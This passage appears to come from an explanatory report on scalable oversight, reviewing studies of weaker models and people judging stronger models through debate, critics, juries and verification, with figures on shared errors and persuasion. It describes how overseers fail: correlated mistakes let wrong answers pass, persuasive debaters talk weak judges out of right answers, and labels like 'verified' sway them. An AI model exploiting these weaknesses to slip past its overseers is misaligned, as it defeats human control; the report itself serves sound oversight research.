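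| Overseer's errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right | Apparent accuracy of stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 | 180 | 99.1% | 73% |
| Shared | 36 | 140 | 95.5% | 80% |

The stronger model's true accuracy is 90% in both cases. An overseer that trusts only its own answers is therefore a strict filter, but it measures a better model's accuracy poorly. When the two models share errors, about five times as many wrong answers get through the filter.

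Adding judges gives limited protection. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, although disagreement among the human raters could explain part of the overlap.

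The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers could not establish why, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

### How much the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They treat it as a game and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability:

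P = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

In one study's debate game, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge wins by picking the right one. The researchers compared models' ratings in this game with their general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions. But more capable debaters were no harder to judge. One debater always defends the right answer, so extra ability on both sides may cancel out.

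For a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time, the estimated success rate was 51.7%. A judge that picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time, so this estimate amounts to almost no oversight.

The figure already allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to succeed, so two links that each work 90% of the time both work 81% of the time. The figure was also extrapolated from fitted lines, not measured on such a chain. The more dependable finding is that the judge's ability mattered in debates, while the debaters' ability hardly did.

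### Weak judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues also tested human judges in their experiment, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, and each person judged one debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. It did not improve with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate in both formats, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% with one adviser and by a similar amount, described earlier, with two debaters.

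Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps human overseers and casts doubt on its value for weaker models. But the people started with far more errors to correct than the models did. Suppose a debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and overturns 15% of its right ones. A judge that starts at 41.3% accuracy gains about 17 points, while one that starts at 85.3% loses about 7. The rates are invented, but these changes are close to the actual results for people and for Claude Sonnet 4, so the two may respond to arguments in much the same way.

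Another part of the study supports this reading. The researchers gave model judges a true or false general belief in the prompt, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, although neither had improved without the added beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve. A belief imposed by a prompt may be easier to change than one a model already holds, so the comparison with people is imperfect.

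The debates could make the weakest judges much less accurate. Gemma-3-4B chose correctly 72.3% of the time before the debates and 47.5% afterwards, slightly below chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format closer to ordinary checking. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they identify right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

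| Stronger model and judge | Solved alone by each | Change in judge's score with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
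| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. If the overseer in the opening example improved by 10 points in this way, it would catch 40 errors instead of 30. Of the answers it accepted, 93.4% would be right, and 47% of its rejections would be justified.

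The judges in the other two pairs checked less often once they had a critic to read, and tended to summarise its opinion instead. The drop in checking was much larger for gpt-oss-20B. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tests its claims. Neither condition was met in these two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether more checking alone would have helped. With only five pairs, general ability could also explain why some judges benefited and others didn't. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain it, because the two logic judges benefited despite being much further behind their partners than the judges that didn't.

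An overseer can also reject too much. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions when it saw them without any argument. When debate changed its verdict, it was usually to correct one of these rejections.

### Small models as judges

An overseer has to run on every answer, so a cheap one is attractive. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general reasoning. The best, Phi-4, agreed with the official marking in 89.6% of cases. However, every judge also saw the correct answer, so the experiment tests whether small models can mark work against an answer key. That is much easier than overseeing a model on questions with no key.

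Even so, 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. For Phi-4, that is six or seven of every 100 verdicts. Some of these may not be real errors. On the HellaSwag benchmark, six judges of different sizes all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they reasoned at length. Such close scores suggest a fault in the marking, which counted an answer as wrong if the software couldn't extract it from the text.

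Discussion among the small judges did not help. In one panel, three copies of Qwen3-4B, run with different amounts of randomness, criticised one another's verdicts. When their first verdicts differed, wrong peers swayed a correct judge in 35% to 40% of cases. The panel was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for the model alone. The best mixed panel that used the full token limit combined Qwen3-4B with two weaker models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and scored 84.5%. Laddha and colleagues don't report a simple vote by those three, so it isn't clear how much of the drop from 87.8% came from persuasion and how much from the weaker models outvoting Qwen3-4B.

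Voting among the strongest judges was harmless but nearly pointless. The best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, just 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern in panels of judges, with one exception. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they deliberated without having to agree. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, but the reverse was true in the mixed panels. Human judges were most accurate, at 65.3%, when their votes were weighted by confidence, and further discussion did not improve their accuracy.

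Telling a judge to be stricter does not reliably reduce its deference. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, a strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began rejecting correct answers. A lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about ten points. The same instructions barely affected Qwen3-14B when it gave quick verdicts.

### Comparing the safeguards

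The simplest safeguard is for the overseer to answer the question before it sees the stronger model's answer. This keeps its judgment independent, which matters because weaker models are easy to persuade, especially with a label such as "verified". Reading a solution can also mislead an overseer. Qwen2.5-3B judged 96.0% of solutions correctly on one mathematics benchmark when it gave a one-word verdict, but 85.5% when it reasoned at length. Laddha and colleagues found that its errors were concentrated on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong result, where it followed the solution's logic instead of checking the answer.

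An independent answer is useful only on questions that the overseer can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. If Flash rejected every Pro solution that differed from its own, it would reject at least four-fifths of the correct ones. A developer could ask the overseer each question several times and give weight to its disagreement only when its answers are consistent.

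Two advocates arguing opposite sides help a judge with questions it can't solve. The clearest gains came when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Without that advantage, debaters can talk a weak judge out of a right answer, as happened with Gemma. A full debate may also be unnecessary. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, later rebuttals added nothing to the gain from one critique. The critic's mistakes were mostly failures to object, as one would expect from a copy of the model that wrote the answer. An equally capable critic from another model family might miss fewer errors.

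Checking steps or evidence reduces how much the overseer has to take on trust. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. This exposed invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol for people in which acceptance depends only on passed checks, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five of them about 3% of the time. The protection is much weaker if one model performs all five checks and makes the same mistake each time.

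Checking is also the safeguard least affected by the gap between the models, because testing an answer can be much easier than finding one. In every pair that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model was more accurate as a verifier (76–91%) than as a solver (60–74%). A verifier that accepted every solution would only have matched the solver's accuracy. A small model may do the same within a narrow field, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions several cases where specialised small verifiers improved a stronger model.

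Some work contains little that an overseer can verify, such as legal argument on a point where experts disagree. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, suggest a test for such cases. They took 15 appeals on which the human judges had split, then gave model judges arguments from more and less skilful advocates on each side. If a model judge favours the more skilful advocate regardless of side, its verdict depends more on the advocacy than on the case. The same test would show whether an overseer of essays or plans is responding to quality or to persuasive writing.

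For tasks with known answers, a developer can start by checking the evidence directly where possible, such as by running the code or recalculating a total. Where no direct check exists, the weaker model can record its own answer, read the stronger model's answer with one independent critique, and test the critique's specific claims before deciding. The developer should then measure how often the weaker model rejects wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, since overall agreement can look high even if it accepts everything.

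That measurement requires many wrong answers, and a strong model gives few. With 100 wrong answers, a rejection rate of 30% has a standard error of nearly five points. Collecting 100 takes about 1,000 graded answers from a model that is 90% accurate, and about 5,000 from one that is 98% accurate. Planting errors is quicker, but an overseer that catches planted errors may still miss the errors that it and the stronger model both make.
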